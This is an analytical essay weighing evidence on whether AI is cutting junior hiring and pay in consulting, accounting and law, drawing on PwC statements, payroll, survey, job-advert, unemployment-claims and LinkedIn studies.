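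PwC's leaders give different accounts of how AI affects hiring. Paul Griggs, who heads the US firm, says it is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Marco Amitrano, who runs the British firm, rejects the claim that AI will lead it to hire fewer young people (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). He instead blames economic instability and low investment, and he expects recruitment across professional services to "push back up".

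The British firm hired about 1,300 entry-level staff in 2026, roughly as many as the year before. However, The Irish Times' *Top consultancies freeze starting salaries as AI threatens pyramid model* (2025) reports that the firm had already cut graduate hiring in 2025, so hiring has not recovered. Both men also have reasons to present their firm's hiring favourably. PwC needs good graduates to keep applying, and it sells advice on AI, which is easier to sell if people think AI is changing PwC's own business.

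The pandemic may also explain the cuts. In *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (2026), Ward-Brennan argues that the pandemic consulting boom gave the Big Four false hopes of double-digit growth. A firm that recruited 100 graduates before the pandemic, 150 during the boom and 110 today would have cut its intake by 27% from the peak, but would still be recruiting more than before the pandemic.

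Law firms provide less evidence of a general fall. In 2025 Clifford Chance, one of the largest international firms, announced job cuts and cited greater use of AI, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). US law firms as a group were increasing their headcount that year. Employers may also blame AI for job cuts caused by weak results, which critics call "AI washing".

### Young workers in exposed jobs

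Studies of many employers do not rely on any one firm's account. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age group. Anthropic reports that they found a 6% to 16% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, and that slower hiring explained more of the fall than people leaving or losing their jobs.

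Payroll records show who has a job, by age, without relying on anyone's memory. A fall in employment concentrated among the young could come from AI or from an ordinary slowdown in office work, because employers that need fewer people tend to cut back on hiring beginners first. If customers simply stopped wanting an occupation's work, older workers should eventually lose jobs too, but the fall would still tend to start with the young.

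Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would easily have shown a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% among exposed workers alone.

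Unemployment figures can leave out people who never got a first job, so Anthropic also tracked how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. From 2024, they became less likely to enter the most exposed occupations, while entry into unexposed ones stayed at about 2% a month. Their average rate of entry into exposed jobs since ChatGPT's launch was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed jobs, a result that is barely statistically significant. Anthropic found no such fall among older workers, and notes that the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to study.

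The comparison can show that AI was the cause only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. The exposed workers included accountants and programmers, and the unexposed workers included cooks and lifeguards. Before ChatGPT, the exposed group earned 47% more, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. Almost any shock to well-paid office work would therefore look like an effect of AI.

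### What employers advertise

Job advertisements show whether firms are changing which jobs they hire for or what they want from the same jobs. Wang and colleagues calculated exposure scores for US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They attribute the change in the average score mainly to reallocation, where firms advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, and redesign, where the tasks in a given kind of job become less exposed.

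Suppose a property firm advertises 60 jobs for accountants with an exposure of 0.6 and 40 for site inspectors with an exposure of 0.2. The average exposure is 0.44. Later it advertises 50 of each, and the accountants' advertisements ask for more meetings with clients, which lowers their exposure to 0.5. The average falls by 0.09, to 0.35. The new mix of jobs alone would have lowered it by 0.04 and the new tasks alone by 0.06. Together these exceed the actual fall by 0.01 because the firm now advertises fewer of the jobs it redesigned.

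In the US data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, redesign for 39.5% and their overlap for the rest. For senior jobs, reallocation accounted for 70.8% of the fall. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so beginners may find fewer openings in some occupations and unfamiliar duties in the jobs that remain.

This calculation shows where the fall in exposure came from, but not why firms changed their advertisements. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered, so the decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT was released. A weak economy explains reallocation more easily than redesign, since a firm short of money has a clear reason to advertise fewer jobs but less reason to rewrite them, though it might combine two jobs into one to save a salary. The percentages describe the change in average exposure,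 so a firm could produce the same figures while hiring more people in total.

### Pay and employers' plans

The best evidence on pay comes from the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of chatbot use to government records and found almost no change in earnings after chatbots arrived. A second round of the study, described by Frank and colleagues, shows that chatbot users and non-users already earned different amounts before ChatGPT existed. Without the earlier records, researchers could easily have mistaken that difference for an effect of AI.

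PwC's figures on AI skills could contain the same mistake. Its 2026 AI Jobs Barometer, quoted by HCAMag, reports that professional services workers with AI skills earn 67% more than people in comparable roles that don't require those skills. But employers may ask for AI skills mainly in jobs that would pay well anyway, so the figure doesn't show that a junior who learns to use a chatbot would get a 67% rise. PwC also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with AI.

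Starting pay at the big consultancies has been flat, so inflation has lowered its real value. According to The Irish Times, packages for new graduates at McKinsey, BCG and Bain in the United States were worth $135,000 to $140,000 in both 2024 and 2025, and the Big Four had not raised consultants' starting salaries since 2022. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, because the freeze at the Big Four began around the time ChatGPT came out, before consultancies could have automated much with it. Flat starting pay fits the prediction that removing expert tasks from a job makes it easier to enter and lower paid, but it also fits a market with too many applicants.

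Frank and colleagues cite other studies that found no harm to workers. A US survey of AI use, linked to official data, found slightly higher wages and no fall in employment or job openings in exposed occupations. Analyses of job postings found that the firms and industries that had adopted AI most had not reduced hiring. These comparisons are more relevant than those between cooks and accountants, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may both buy it and recruit.

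Employers could also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. A professional firm recruits juniors partly as future partners, so if it expects to need fewer partners in ten years, it can cut its intake long before software takes over the juniors' work. In a randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new kinds of role and more training. Randomisation means the experiment can isolate the effect of those beliefs, but it measured plans, and employers may act differently when a budget falls short.

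### Weakness before ChatGPT

If AI caused the trouble in exposed jobs, most of it should have come after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Frank and colleagues tested this with monthly unemployment insurance claims from US states between January 2015 and October 2025. They roughly estimated the probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits by dividing the group's claimants by its number of employed people.

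Workers in exposed groups, such as computing and office support, usually have a lower risk than workers in unexposed ones, such as construction. This advantage shrank quickly from early 2022, and in some quarters of 2023 to 2025 it disappeared. But the risk in the most exposed groups began to rise months before ChatGPT launched and levelled off afterwards. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, came out in June 2022, but it can't explain a similar rise among office and legal workers.

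Interest rates fit the timing better. The US central bank began to raise them eight months before ChatGPT's release, and when rates rose, unemployment risk rose more in exposed occupations. In a model that leaves out interest rates, exposure seems to have a large effect after November 2022. Once Frank and colleagues allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the effect was no longer significant, and it explained less than a thousandth of the variation. High rates discourage company takeovers and new projects, which give lawyers, accountants and consultants much of their work.

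This result doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Rates were high in the same years that firms adopted chatbots, so a statistical model may attribute the effect of one to the other. A better test will be possible if rates stay low for a while. A recovery in exposed jobs would then suggest that high rates were the cause, while no recovery would make AI a more likely cause.

Unemployment insurance claims also leave out most new graduates, who have no previous job to claim for. Frank and colleagues therefore analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. The gaps opened before ChatGPT was released, in some cases by as much as a year. The earliest gaps also came before the first rise in interest rates, so higher rates can't fully explain them either. Over-hiring during the pandemic is a possible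 reason, since firms that had filled their junior posts then would have needed fewer people afterwards.

A third part of the study matched graduates with the content of university courses. After ChatGPT's release, those who had studied more of the material that language models can handle found their first jobs faster. They also earned more if they entered occupations highly exposed to AI, although the salaries are a data company's estimates. If employers had started to replace such knowledge with AI, these graduates should have done worse.

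The study is strong evidence against the view that AI began to hurt exposed workers in November 2022. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the claims data end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, before AI agents spread in 2026. The gap that Anthropic found in young people's hiring also opened in 2024, which is rather late for a problem that began in early 2022. High interest rates and over-hiring may have caused the first fall, and AI may since have reduced the number of jobs that firms refill. Frank also holds a position at an institute run by Microsoft, which sells AI, though the claims data come from the government and other researchers can check them.

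None of these employment studies assigned AI to employers at random, so factors other than AI could have distorted their comparisons. A large professional firm could produce better evidence by introducing the same software in some randomly chosen offices a year before the others and publishing how many juniors each office recruited.
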